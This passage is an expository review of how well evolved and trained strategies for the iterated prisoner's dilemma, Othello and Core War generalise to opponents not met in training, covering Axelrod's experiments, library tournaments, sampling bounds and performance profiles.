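Selection makes the problem worse because the algorithm keeps whatever scores highest on the formula, which favours strategies that the formula overrates as well as strategies that are actually good. The formula's accuracy on programs that people wrote without knowing it therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on programs bred to score well on it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

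Axelrod did not report any matches between the specialists and the other 55 entries. The online archive for his work does not include his original genetic algorithm code, according to *Evolving New Strategies* (University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems, 1996). However, Knight and colleagues have got all 63 tournament programs running again, so researchers could breed new specialists against the eight and measure how they do against the other 55.

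### A population as its own environment

In a second experiment, Axelrod dropped the representatives and had each of the 20 strategies play the other 19, so the opponents changed as the population evolved. This is called coevolution. He did ten runs.

In a typical run, cooperation first declined. Few of the initial random strategies responded to what their opponents did, and the best response to an unresponsive opponent is to defect. As mutual defection spread, scores fell across the population. After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed, because some strategies had begun to reciprocate cooperation. They did very well with each other without letting defectors exploit them for long, so they had more offspring, and both cooperation and average scores rose.

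Coevolution makes it harder for a strategy to succeed by exploiting a single weak opponent, because selection tends to remove that opponent. But a population that has evolved to cooperate tests strategies on very little else. If everyone cooperates from the first round, a strategy uses at most four of the 64 entries in its table: up to three while the imaginary rounds are still in its memory, and then the entry for three rounds of mutual cooperation for the rest of the match. The entries for responding to a defection during the match have no effect on its score.

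Mutation can then change those entries without affecting scores. At Axelrod's mutation rate, about a quarter of the unused entries would differ from their original values after 50 generations. In practice the decay would be slower, because occasional mutants that defect would give an advantage to strategies that still punish defection. Even so, a population could lose much of its ability to retaliate while its average score stayed high.

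Axelrod also noticed that some three-round histories rarely occurred, so the genes that determined the responses to them made little difference to a strategy's success. These genes could still become universal in a population because its members were descended from the same few ancestors. Similarly, the close resemblance of the first experiment's TFT-like strategies to TFT against the eight representatives doesn't show how they would respond to histories that the eight seldom produced.

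### Early tests against outside opponents

Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether coevolved strategies performed well outside their own population. Their genetic algorithm scored each strategy on its matches with the rest of its population, as in Axelrod's second experiment. Cooperation almost always became dominant, and the populations had nearly always converged by about generation 250.

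Some of these populations consisted of naive cooperators, which a strategy that defected first could exploit. When such a strategy appeared, the population's average score dropped suddenly, then recovered once less naive cooperators emerged that could do well against the exploiter. A high average score within the population therefore didn't show that its members could handle a defector. A plausible explanation is that the cooperators had lost responses to defection that they weren't using, although other causes could produce the same collapse.

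Darwen and Yao reduced this problem by adding one strong strategy that did not evolve. Every member of the population had to play it in addition to the other members. The resulting strategies did better against opponents from the round robin, as expected, and also against opponents that had not been in it. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same two experiments, which examined what conditions evolve the best strategies and how robust those strategies are.

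This result probably differs from Axelrod's, where fixed opponents led to specialisation, because less of the score depended on them. In Axelrod's experiment, strategies earned points only against fixed opponents. In Darwen and Yao's, only one of many opponents was fixed, so exploiting it would have brought little benefit, but having to play it could still keep useful responses from disappearing.

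Yao and Darwen (1995), in *An experimental study of n-person iterated prisoner's dilemma games*, found that the environment in which strategies evolved also affected how well they generalised in games with more than two players. In their experiments, cooperation was less likely to emerge in large groups than in small ones.

Another approach was to evolve several specialised strategies and use them together. *Automatic modularization by speciation* (1996) identifies poor generalisation and sudden mass extinctions as problems with earlier coevolution. It uses fitness sharing, which reduces the rewards for strategies that resemble many others, so the population splits into several "species" instead of converging on one. A separate algorithm then draws on the whole population's strategies to play a match. This method generalised significantly better than earlier ones, and most of the improvement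 came from using the whole population instead of its best member.

A follow-up, *Speciation as automatic categorical modularization* (1997), reports that the combined system outperformed TFT against test opponents it had not played in training. This is much better evidence of generalisation than a high score within the training population. However, TFT is a fairly modest standard, since it wasn't the best available response even to Axelrod's first field.

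## Strategies trained against the Axelrod-Python library

In Axelrod's 1987 experiment, a strategy could raise its score a lot by exploiting one of its eight opponents. In a pool of 170, scoring 5 points a round instead of 3 against one opponent raises a strategy's average by only 0.012. To score well in a pool that large, a strategy has to play in ways that work against many opponents, and those seem more likely to work against new opponents too.

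The Axelrod-Python library made it practical to train strategies against a large pool of opponents. More than 50 people have contributed code to it, including strategies from published papers, winners of earlier tournaments and their own inventions. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies against the library's collection and then ran a tournament with 176 entrants. Their trained strategies took the top eleven places.

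### How the training worked

Harper and colleagues started from several templates, each with settings that a search algorithm could adjust:

- A lookup table lists a move for each combination of the opponent's first few moves, the opponent's latest moves and the player's own latest moves. The most successful one, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, uses two of each, so it has 2^6 = 64 entries.
- A "gambler" is a lookup table that contains probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed moves. In one trained gambler, 52 of the 64 probabilities were 0 or 1, so it rarely left anything to chance.
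- A finite state machine is always in one of a small number of states. Its current state and the opponent's last move determine what it plays and which state it enters next.
- A hidden Markov model also moves between states, but it picks its moves and its next state at random, using probabilities set in training.
- A small neural network calculates its move from 17 facts about the match, such as the opponent's first two moves and each player's total number of defections. Five units in the middle layer were enough for good results.

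Axelrod's 1987 strategies also had 64 entries for possible histories, but these covered only the last three rounds. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 uses its 64 entries to cover the last two rounds and the opponent's opening moves. Harper and colleagues found that lookup tables that included the opponent's opening moves generally did better than those that didn't.

For most templates, Harper and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm much like Axelrod's. By default it kept a population of 40 strategies and played each one against every training opponent many times. The best ten survived, and mutation and crossover produced variants to fill the other 30 places. After 500 generations, a run had tried about 15,000 candidates, compared with at most 1,000 in one of Axelrod's runs. For the gamblers, Harper and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves through the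 range of possible settings towards the best ones found so far.

### The 176-strategy tournament

Matches lasted 200 rounds, but the strategies didn't have access to this number. Harper and colleagues left out strategies that broke the rules, for example by using the length of the match to defect in the last round. They ran the whole tournament 50,000 times because 53 of the strategies made random choices.

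EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 came first with an average of 2.955 points a round. A hidden Markov model got 2.954 and a 16-state machine got 2.952. These differences are too small to mean much, but the best strategy that Harper and colleagues had not trained, DBS, was well behind with 2.857. DBS is a human-designed strategy for games with noise that analyses its opponent's behaviour. TFT won none of the 50,000 runs.

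The top strategies were never the first to defect. They cooperated with each other, retaliated quickly against low-ranked opponents and exploited some of them. Axelrod's specialists had always defected on the first move. Harper and colleagues suggest that the training pool may have kept the search away from more exploitative strategies, because several strategies in the pool retaliate harshly.

Running the tournament 50,000 times measures very precisely how the strategies do against this pool, but not how they would do against other pools. Most of the opponents had probably been used in training. Harper and colleagues trained most of their strategies on version 2.2.0 of the library and held the tournament with version 2.13.0, which had added DBS and several others. The trained strategies also played each other. So the field contained some new opponents, but too few to affect the ranking much.

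### Adding Axelrod's entrants to the pool

Knight and colleagues ran a better test, a tournament of 272 strategies that combined the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament with 209 from the library. Trained strategies took 11 of the top 13 places. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 came first with 2.802 points a round, compared with 2.735 for Borufsen's program, the best of Axelrod's entrants. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 also came first when only the library strategies played.

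Most of the 63 programs seem to have been new to the trained strategies. Knight and colleagues left the library's Python copies of them out of the 272, but the trained strategies could have played against such copies in training. In their list of the 176 players, Harper and colleagues credit only two, Eatherley and Tester, to Axelrod's paper on the second tournament. At least four other programs from that tournament (TFT, tit for two tats, Revised Downing and RANDOM) appear under different credits. The strategies were trained with an older version of the library, which probably contained no more of the 63 programs than this list does. The overlap with the first tournament is now larger, since the Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* gives Python versions of all its top five entries.

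Even so, this is a weak test of generalisation, because the 63 programs make up only 23% of the field. If a trained strategy outscores a rival by 0.03 points a round against the 209 library strategies, the rival must outscore it by 0.10 against Axelrod's entrants to tie overall. A trained strategy could therefore do rather badly against the new opponents and still keep its rank. Many of the new opponents also behaved in familiar ways, because their authors had imitated TFT.

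One change in the ranking suggests that the trained strategies lost some of their advantage. Omega TFT, a version of TFT that people designed to break out of alternating defections, came 12th among the library strategies alone. With Axelrod's entrants in the field, it overtook eight trained strategies and came third, 0.016 points behind the winner. If the library part of the field was essentially the same in both tournaments, Omega TFT must have scored higher against Axelrod's entrants than each of those eight did. The trained strategies still did well in the enlarged field, but most of them were probably not the best available choice against Axelrod's entrants.

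A direct test would rank the strategies by their scores against the 63 programs alone. Knight and colleagues have already played the necessary matches.

### What happened with noise

Harper and colleagues also ran their 176-strategy tournament with a 5% chance of flipping each move. They had trained a few strategies under this level of noise, and these have "Noise 05" in their names. The table shows points per round, with ranks in brackets.

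| Strategy | Without noise | With 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 2.955 (1) | below 15th place |
| Evolved HMM 5 (hidden Markov model) | 2.954 (2) | 2.392 (6) |
| Evolved FSM 16 (finite state machine) | 2.952 (3) | 2.375 (10) |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 2.919 (5) | 2.515 (3) |
| Evolved ANN 5 (neural network) | 2.912 (7) | 2.410 (4) |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | 2.864 (11) | 2.534 (2) |
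| DBS | 2.857 (12) | 2.573 (1) |
| Omega TFT | 2.841 (15) | 2.387 (8) |

DBS won about three quarters of the noisy runs. Nine of the top eleven strategies in the noise-free tournament had trained without noise, and seven of these nine ranked lower with noise. Four of them, all lookup tables or gamblers, dropped out of the top 15, including the noise-free winner. Harper and colleagues explain that a table based on the last two rounds has trouble with noise because the same few moves can be a probe, an apology or a retaliation. The other templates can take more of the match into account.

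Training with noise lowered scores only slightly in the ordinary tournament, which had no noise. The 16-state machine trained with noise scored 0.033 points less than its noise-free counterpart there and 0.140 more in the noisy tournament. The neural network trained with noise scored 0.048 less and 0.124 more. A designer who didn't know whether there would be noise would do well to train with it. Not every template trained this way did well, though, and a gambler trained with noise came only 11th in the noisy tournament.

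DBS's win also depended on the amount of noise. Harper and colleagues report that it doesn't win at 1% noise with its default settings, but they didn't adjust its setting for the expected noise level.

Some of the programs from 1980, by contrast, ranked higher with noise. In the 272-strategy field, the best of them came 16th without noise, fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of these programs were too elaborate for Axelrod's highly cooperative tournament, where their extra mechanisms were of little use. If so, the original ranking undervalued abilities that the tournament rarely tested.

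These comparisons don't isolate the effect of new opponents, because noise disrupts the strategy's own moves as well as changing how its opponents behave. A strategy may fail because it misinterprets its opponents' moves or because it can't recover from its own mistakes.

### Thousands of random fields

Even without noise or new opponents, a strategy might depend on the particular mix of strategies in the library. An informal test in 2015 placed an earlier evolved lookup table, which was then winning the library's tournament, in random fields with up to 25 other strategies. Its reported average rank was near the middle, about the same as TFT's, but this was probably due to a coding error. The script seems to have recorded where the last-placed strategy appeared in the entry list, instead of the rank of the strategy under test. If the tested strategy rarely comes last, that number averages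 about half the size of the field, however well the strategy does.

*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* used the same idea on a much larger scale. In each trial, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a set of 195 and chose a match length of up to 200 rounds. They ran these strategies in four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one in which each round had a fixed chance of being the last, and one with both noise and a random ending. About 11,420 trials produced some 45,700 tournaments.

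To compare tournaments of different sizes, they divided each strategy's rank by the largest possible rank, so that 0 means first place and 1 means last. The table gives the median of this figure for some leading strategies. It covers only tournaments with at most 10% noise and at most a 10% chance of ending after each round. A dash means the strategy was not in the top 15.

| Strategy | Standard | Noise | Random ending | Noise and random ending |
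|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.043 | – |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.000 | – |
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 0.011 | – | 0.049 | – |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| DBS | 0.071 | 0.000 | – | – |

Ten of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments came from the work of Harper and colleagues. TFT's median rank in these tournaments was 0.34, about a third of the way down the field. Because the fields were random, the trained strategies' success didn't depend on one mix of library strategies. But the fields came from the same library as the training opponents, so this is evidence about new mixes of the same strategies more than about new opponents.

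Glynatsi, Knight and Harper conclude that no strategy performed well in every type of tournament, though a few generalised better than the rest. The table shows only that no strategy was the best in all four types. Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 was in the top four in each. They also infer from DBS's median rank of 0 that it won every noisy tournament it entered, but that median only means it won at least half of them.

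How well the trained strategies generalise also depends on the range of conditions. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) included every noise level from 0 to 100%. None of the strategies from the 2017 work made the top 15 in noisy tournaments, either across all noise levels or across only those below 50%. Levels above 50% are of little practical interest because the noise reverses most of a strategy's moves, but the results below 50% suggest that training with 5% noise doesn't prepare a strategy for much larger amounts.

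### Matching the field's cooperation rate

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper also looked for properties that successful strategies share. Their main finding is that a winner usually cooperates about as often as the average strategy in its tournament, except in tournaments with both noise and a random ending. They recommend that strategies adapt to how cooperative the field is.

Across all entrants, not just winners, the correlation between this ratio and normalised rank was −0.33 in standard tournaments, 0.33 with noise, −0.07 with a random ending and 0.62 with both noise and a random ending. A lower rank is better, so strategies that cooperated more than average tended to do better in standard tournaments and worse in noisy ones.

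The paper then fits a linear regression that includes several other features, such as how often a strategy cooperates after the opponent exploits it. For standard tournaments, the regression explains 54% of the variation in rank. The coefficient for the cooperation ratio is −0.468, so a strategy with a ratio 0.1 higher would finish about five places better in a field of 100, other features being equal. The paper treats the negative coefficient as a reason to cooperate less than average. That seems to be a mistake, because the negative sign means that more cooperation goes with a better rank.

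The evidence for matching the field's cooperation rate therefore comes mainly from the winners. It is also unclear how much matching helps by itself. TFT copies its opponents, so it cooperates about as often as they do, and Glynatsi, Knight and Harper suggest that this could explain its early success. Yet in their standard tournaments, TFT's median rank was much worse than those of the trained strategies. The trained strategies seem to benefit from being selective. They cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones, so they can have an average cooperation rate for a different reason than TFT does.

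### Training to take over a population

All the training described so far aimed to maximize a strategy's points. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), Knight, Harper and colleagues also trained three finite state machines to spread through a population, using a Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step, the model copies one member, chosen with probability proportional to its points, and removes another at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over.

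Each training run began with half the population using the candidate strategy and the other half using one of 150 library strategies. The candidate's score was its average probability of taking over the population. Two of the trained machines, TF1 and TF2, evolved a recognition signal that nobody had programmed. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. If the opponent has made the same moves, TF1 then cooperates until the opponent defects again. It ends up defecting against nearly all other opponents.

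The signal suits the opponents these machines met in training. In a population of 12 that starts with six copies of TF1, five of each copy's eleven opponents are also TF1, so cooperating with copies and defecting against everyone else scores well. In a round robin with 176 entrants, at most one of a machine's many opponents is a copy, and the signal's defection makes strategies that would have cooperated less likely to do so. TF1 and TF2 each outscored more than 130 opponents in the 176-strategy tournament, but neither was in the top 15 on points.

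The third machine, TF3, has no such signal. It was trained with a smaller population, fewer states and 1% noise, so it is hard to tell which of these differences explains the missing signal.

The two goals produced different strengths. In populations of 14, TF1 and TF2 ranked second and third at resisting a single invader of another type. TF1 succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a strategy with no advantage. But they ranked only 46th and 30th at invading when they started as a single copy. The best invader was Evolved FSM 16, which had trained only to score points in tournaments. It took over the population 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a strategy with no advantage. At first, a lone invader plays almost entirely against other strategies, so its situation is closer to a tournament than to a population in which half the members are copies of itself.

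## Measuring performance against strategies never met in training

Knight and colleagues tested the library's trained strategies against Axelrod's entrants because those programs were already available. Another approach is to define exactly which set of strategies the test opponents come from, then draw as many as the test needs. Chong and colleagues worked out how many opponents must be drawn to estimate reliably how well a strategy generalises, and found that coevolution can make strategies worse against opponents outside their own population.

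### How many test opponents are enough?

Chong and colleagues study strategies that remember only the previous round. Each strategy specifies a first move and a reply to each combination of the two players' last moves. With two choices per move, it has five entries, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible strategies, and a strategy can play all of them. Chong and colleagues also use versions of the game with intermediate levels of cooperation. Three choices give 3^10 = 59,049 strategies, and four give 4^17, or about 17 billion. Playing that many is impractical, so they draw N of them at random and average the results.

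Let G be a strategy's true expected result and Ĝ its average against the N test opponents. If g_j is the difference between its result against opponent j and G, the error of the estimate is

Ĝ − G = (1/N) Σ_j g_j.

Each g_j is zero on average. Because the draws are independent, the product of two different g's is also zero on average. Squaring the error therefore leaves only the N squared terms, and the expected squared error is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the strategy's results. Chebyshev's inequality states that the probability of an error of at least ε is no more than the expected squared error divided by ε²:

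P(|Ĝ − G| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(Nε²).

We usually don't know σ², but results that lie in a range of width R can't have a variance above R²/4. They reach that maximum when half of them are at each end of the range. If we express ε as a fraction of R, the bound becomes

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 1/(4Nε²).

With 500 test opponents, the chance of an error of at least 5% of the range is at most 20%. With 10,000, the chance of an error of at least 4% of the range is at most 1.6%. These bounds don't depend on the number of possible opponents, so a sample of 500 gives the same bound for 17 billion strategies as for 59,049.

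The Chebyshev bound is very conservative. In the four-choice game, it guarantees with 97.5% probability that an estimate from 500 opponents is within 14 percentage points of the true win rate, but the actual error averaged about 1.5 points. In *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (2012), Chong, Tiňo and colleagues get tighter margins by using the fact that the average of many results is approximately normally distributed. With this method, a margin of 5% of the range with 95% confidence requires at most 385 opponents, compared with 2,000 under the Chebyshev bound.

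They also recommend comparing two strategies on the same test opponents and analysing the differences, instead of having the two play each other. In one example, the strategies had true win rates of 42% and 31%. They detected the difference in all ten trials with a sample of 400 opponents, but not in all ten with 300.

### Coevolution can make generalisation worse

In their 2008 experiment, Chong and colleagues evolved populations of 20 strategies for 300 generations. In each generation every strategy played every other and itself for 150 rounds. The ten with the most points survived, and mutated copies of them filled the other ten places. The payoffs were Axelrod's, except that mutual cooperation earned 4 points instead of 3. The table shows how the top strategy in the population did against all possible strategies, averaged over 30 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

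| Game | Measure | First generation | After 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | Win rate | 51.8% ± 6.3 | 18.5% ± 9.2 |
| Two choices | Points per round | 3.06 ± 0.05 | 2.81 ± 0.14 |
| Three choices | Win rate | 59.5% ± 7.5 | 52.0% ± 9.1 |
| Three choices | Points per round | 2.87 ± 0.06 | 2.85 ± 0.10 |

In the two-choice game, the evolved strategies were clearly worse than the best of 20 random ones. A lack of search can't explain this result, because a run created about 3,000 offspring and only 32 different strategies exist. In the three-choice game, the top strategy showed no clear change.

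The win rate exaggerates the problem because it counts draws as losses. Two strategies that cooperate throughout both "lose", and TFT, which can never outscore an opponent, has a win rate of zero. Selection in this experiment was supposed to increase points, so there was no reason for wins to increase, but points fell too.

Chong and colleagues attribute the fall to a drift towards naive cooperators. Once everyone cooperates, selection does little to preserve the ability to punish defectors, as in Axelrod's 1987 coevolving populations. Always-cooperate makes up 12.5% of the strategies in the two-choice game but only about 1% in the three-choice game, so random drift is much more likely to produce it with two choices. At the end of the runs, always-cooperate made up about 12% of the population with two choices and 0.2% with three.

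That is probably only part of the explanation. Against all 32 strategies, always-cooperate averages 2 points a round and never wins. If 12% of the top strategies were always-cooperate, they would account for about half of the fall in points but only 6 of the 33 percentage points by which the win rate fell. Other cooperative strategies, which also seldom win, must account for much of the rest.

The top three strategies in the three-choice populations also came to beat fewer opponents between them, which the table doesn't show. In the first generation, 78% of all opponents could be beaten by at least one of the three. After 300 generations, this had fallen to 56%. The best strategy was about as good as before, but the other two no longer made up for its weaknesses.

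### Testing against good opponents

Drawing every possible strategy with equal probability favours defection. Against the 32 strategies of the two-choice game, always-defect averages 3 points a round and TFT only about 2.75, because many of the 32 keep cooperating with a defector or return to cooperation every other round. With Axelrod's lower payoff for mutual cooperation, TFT would be even further behind. Axelrod's entrants would have submitted always-defect if they had relied on a test like this.

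Chong and colleagues note that people usually care more about opponents they are likely to meet, and suggest a way to find "good" ones without human experts. They draw a large random sample of strategies, play them all against each other and keep the one with the most points. Repeating this 20 times gives 20 test opponents. Each sample is larger than the number of strategies an evolutionary run can produce, so the winner has beaten more competition than the evolved strategies have, and the evolved strategies have probably never met it.

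Evolved strategies won less often against these opponents than against random ones, but a player in the IPD can score more against a stronger opponent. In the three-choice game, the evolved strategies earned more points against the winners of samples of 10,000 than against the winners of samples of 50 or 100, because the winners of the larger samples reciprocated cooperation.

The size of the drop in wins is clearest in a follow-up on the four-choice game, *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, in which Chong, Tiňo and Yao tested whether keeping a population varied improves generalisation. They evolved 30 strategies for 600 generations and measured win rates against 100,000 random opponents and 20 good ones, each the best of a million. The table gives some of their results. "Any of the top five" is the share of opponents that at least one of the population's top five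 strategies could beat.

| Method | Top strategy, random opponents | Top strategy, good opponents | Any of the top five, random | Any of the top five, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coevolution | 61.6% | 31.4% | 73.7% | 40.2% |
| Five times the mutation rate | 46.8% | 17.7% | 81.9% | 49.0% |
| Implicit fitness sharing | 55.3% | 22.5% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Pareto coevolution | 69.4% | 36.0% | 91.6% | 63.8% |
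| Competitive fitness sharing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 95.0% | 100% |

Implicit fitness sharing splits the reward between strategies that do equally well against the same opponent. Pareto coevolution prefers strategies that no other member of the population matches or beats against every opponent. Both made the populations more varied, but neither significantly improved the top strategy. They helped only when the top five strategies were scored as a team, with the right member always chosen for each opponent. In practice, a player would have to work out during the match which member to use, and might lose points while doing so.

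Competitive fitness sharing gives extra credit for beating opponents that few others can beat. The populations it produced succeeded because they mostly defected, which is a very good way to outscore opponents when draws count as losses. Variety had little to do with their success. Against each other, such strategies would earn only about 1 point a round, compared with 4 if they cooperated.

The figures for good opponents are also less certain than their confidence intervals imply. The intervals cover the variation between 30 runs, but a different set of 20 test opponents could have given different results. For a single strategy tested on 20 opponents, the Chebyshev bound allows up to a 31% chance of an error of 20 percentage points or more.

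### Training on random opponents

The obvious way to do well against a known distribution of opponents is to train on it. In their 2012 work, Chong and colleagues drew a new random sample of opponents in every generation and used each strategy's average result against that sample as its fitness, so the strategies in the population no longer played each other.

They tried this in the three-choice IPD and in Othello, a board game in which players capture pieces by surrounding them. An Othello strategy was a list of 64 weights, one for each square, which the program used to judge the position after each possible move. The table shows the average win rate of the final top strategy.

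| Fitness based on | Three-choice IPD | Othello, playing black |
|---|---|---|
| The other members of the population | 87.3% | 74.5% |
| 50 random opponents | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| 500 random opponents | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| 50,000 random opponents | 90.9% | 90.6% |

The populations had 50 members, so training on 50 random opponents needed the same number of matches as ordinary coevolution. It gave better results in both games and removed most of the large swings in performance from one generation to the next. The larger samples required more matches, and in the IPD, performance did not improve beyond 500 opponents.

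Ordinary coevolution reached 87.3% in the 2012 experiment but only 52.0% in the 2008 experiment with the same game. The populations were larger in 2012, but the main reason for the difference is probably that selection now rewarded wins, which the test also measured. Some of what looked like poor generalisation in 2008 was a mismatch between the goals of training and testing.

The results of Chong and colleagues contradict their claim that always-defect has the highest possible win rate in the IPD however the test opponents are distributed. Always-defect draws with any strategy that opens with full defection and answers defection with defection. In the three-choice game that is one strategy in nine, so always-defect wins 88.9% of its matches. A strategy that opens with the intermediate move and then always defects fully wins 91.4%, because its opening leads some of those opponents to cooperate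 later. These two figures are the lowest and highest final win rates in the runs with random opponents. Training had produced a strategy that exploited the test distribution in a way the designers had not expected.

Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, asked whether training on random opponents also prepares an Othello player for strong ones. They compared five methods, giving each one a million games per run and 120 runs:

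- In random sampling, candidates play only random opponents.
- In one-population coevolution, candidates play each other.
- In two-population coevolution, candidates play a second population, which evolves to tell good candidates from bad ones.
- Two mixed methods take half of the opponents from one of these forms of coevolution and half from random sampling.

They then tested the final players in two ways, against random opponents and in a round robin between the five methods.

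| Training method | Score against random opponents | Score in the round robin |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Two populations, half random | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| One population, half random | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| One population | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Two populations | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Random sampling tied for first place against random opponents but came fourth of five in the round robin. The method that won the round robin came third against random opponents. Both tests used opponents that the players had not met in training, so whether a method generalises depends on which unseen opponents it faces.

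Random opponents are mostly weak. Jaśkowski and colleagues generated 500,000 of them, and none scored 80% against other random players. The two training methods that did worst on this test averaged about 80%. Random opponents still seem useful in training, because adding them improved both forms of coevolution on both tests. Jaśkowski and colleagues suspect that random opponents stop a population from forgetting how to beat opponents that have died out, but they didn't test this.

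Testing against a single expert opponent can be just as misleading. Another Othello study, *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning* (Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2013), found that evolutionary methods produced the best players against one fixed, hand-designed opponent, but a combination of coevolution and learning from self-play did better against a pool of opponents it had not seen.

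### Performance profiles

An average can hide such differences because good results against weak opponents make up for bad results against strong ones. In *The Performance Profile*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2016) therefore sort opponents into 100 bands by strength, measured by each opponent's average score against random players, and plot the strategy's average score for each band.

Random draws almost never produce very strong or very weak opponents, so they evolve opponents to fill the extreme bands. This could bias the profile towards the kinds of opponent that evolution tends to produce, although they report that the bias is negligible in Othello.

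They applied the method to the same five training methods in Othello and in a nine-choice IPD, where the player with more points won the match. In the IPD, random sampling averaged 96.8% against random opponents and two-population coevolution with half random opponents averaged 95.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the profiles, random sampling did better against weak opponents and the mixed method did much better against strong ones. Against the strongest band, random sampling scored 17 to 26 percentage points less than each of the other four methods, including the one with the worst overall average.

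In Othello, the two methods with the best averages against randomly sampled opponents were the two worst against the strongest ones. Strong opponents are so rare in a random sample that the averages did not reflect this weakness.

The overall score is the average across the bands, weighted by how common each band is, so a reader who expects mostly strong opponents can use the profile to recalculate it with different weights. In the 2013 Othello experiment, random sampling was a better choice than the winner of the round robin against opponents below a strength of about 68%, but a worse one against stronger opponents.

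A profile that sorts opponents by strength puts two of them in the same band if they have the same average score against random players, even if they have different weaknesses. In the IPD, it would also be useful to separate opponents that punish defection from those that don't.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only the error from using a sample of opponents instead of the whole distribution. It assumes independent draws from the distribution that matters, but tournament entrants are not drawn that way. The people who entered Axelrod's second tournament had all read the same report on the first one, and many drew the same lessons from it. Testing a strategy against a thousand random lookup tables can measure its performance against such tables very precisely, but reveals little about how it would do against these entrants. Jaśkowski and colleagues make a similar point about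 their two Othello tests. Which test is more useful depends on how often each kind of strategy occurs in the real world, and that is hard to find out.

The bound also assumes a single strategy chosen before the test. Developers more often test many candidates and report the best result, which biases the estimate upwards. Suppose 20 strategies all have a true win rate of 50%, and each plays 100 random opponents. Each estimate then has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to win about 59% of its matches. The bias is usually smaller when all the candidates play the same opponents, because their errors tend to go in the same direction, but it doesn't disappear.

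A simple correction follows from the original bound. The probability that at least one of K estimates has an error of ε or more can't exceed the sum of the K separate probabilities, so

P(any error ≥ ε) ≤ K/(4Nε²).

If this probability is small, the estimate for the winner is reliable whichever candidate wins. With 20 candidates, the earlier guarantee (at most a 20% chance of an error of 5% or more) requires 10,000 test opponents instead of 500. With 15,000 candidates, about as many as Harper and colleagues tried in one training run, it would require 7.5 million.

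Fortunately, Chebyshev's inequality is wasteful here. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard result for averages of independent values in a fixed range, gives

P(any error ≥ ε) ≤ 2K exp(−2Nε²).

The required number of opponents now grows only with the logarithm of K, and about 2,400 are enough for the 15,000 candidates.

Both corrections require a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the test results. An evolutionary algorithm that reuses the same test opponents violates this requirement, because each generation's results determine the next generation's candidates. K must then count every strategy the algorithm could have produced. Even for the 2^70 tables in Axelrod's 1987 experiment, Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 10,200 opponents, provided they are drawn at random from the distribution of interest. Axelrod used eight opponents that he had not chosen at random.

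It is usually easier to choose the winner on one sample of opponents and measure its performance on a separate one, as Chong and colleagues did in their Othello experiments. K is then 1 again, and 500 opponents give the original guarantee. The second sample gives this guarantee only once, because a developer who sees a disappointing score, changes the strategy and tests it on the same opponents has started selecting on them too.

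## Unseen opponents in Core War and Go

Testing an agent against more opponents doesn't help much if someone later studies the agent and builds an opponent to beat it. In Core War experiments, training against a growing list of earlier winners made programs better against human-written opponents they had never met. But in Go, similar training produced an agent that beat nearly all the attackers it had met and still lost to newly trained ones.

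### Core War and the Digital Red Queen loop

Since 1984, hobbyists have played Core War by writing short programs, called warriors, in an assembly-like language. A simulator places the warriors at random in a circular memory of 8,000 cells and runs one instruction from each in turn. The last warrior running wins. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions. One instruction, DAT, kills any process that executes it. Some warriors scatter DATs through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent before striking.

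Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. Their loop works as follows:

1. Start with one warrior, which a human wrote in these experiments.
2. Evolve a new warrior that scores as well as possible in a battle with all the earlier winners.
3. Add the best one to the list, leave the older ones unchanged, and go back to step 2.

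A battle between N warriors is worth N points, divided equally among the time steps, and the warriors still running at each step share that step's points. If one of two warriors crashes the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. If both survive to the end, they tie with 1 point each.

Within a round, the search picks an existing warrior at random, prompts the language model to modify it, and runs the result in the simulator. The prompt includes a manual for the game and the warrior's code, but no battle results, so adaptation to particular opponents comes from selection. To keep the warriors varied, the search sorts them by how many processes they start and how much memory they access, and keeps the best one of each type. When Kumar and colleagues made all warriors compete for a single place instead, the results were worse, especially in later rounds.

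### One fixed opponent or a growing list

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues also evolved warriors against a single fixed opponent. They ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors, which produced 294 evolved warriors. The table shows how these and a strong warrior from the full loop did against the human-written ones.

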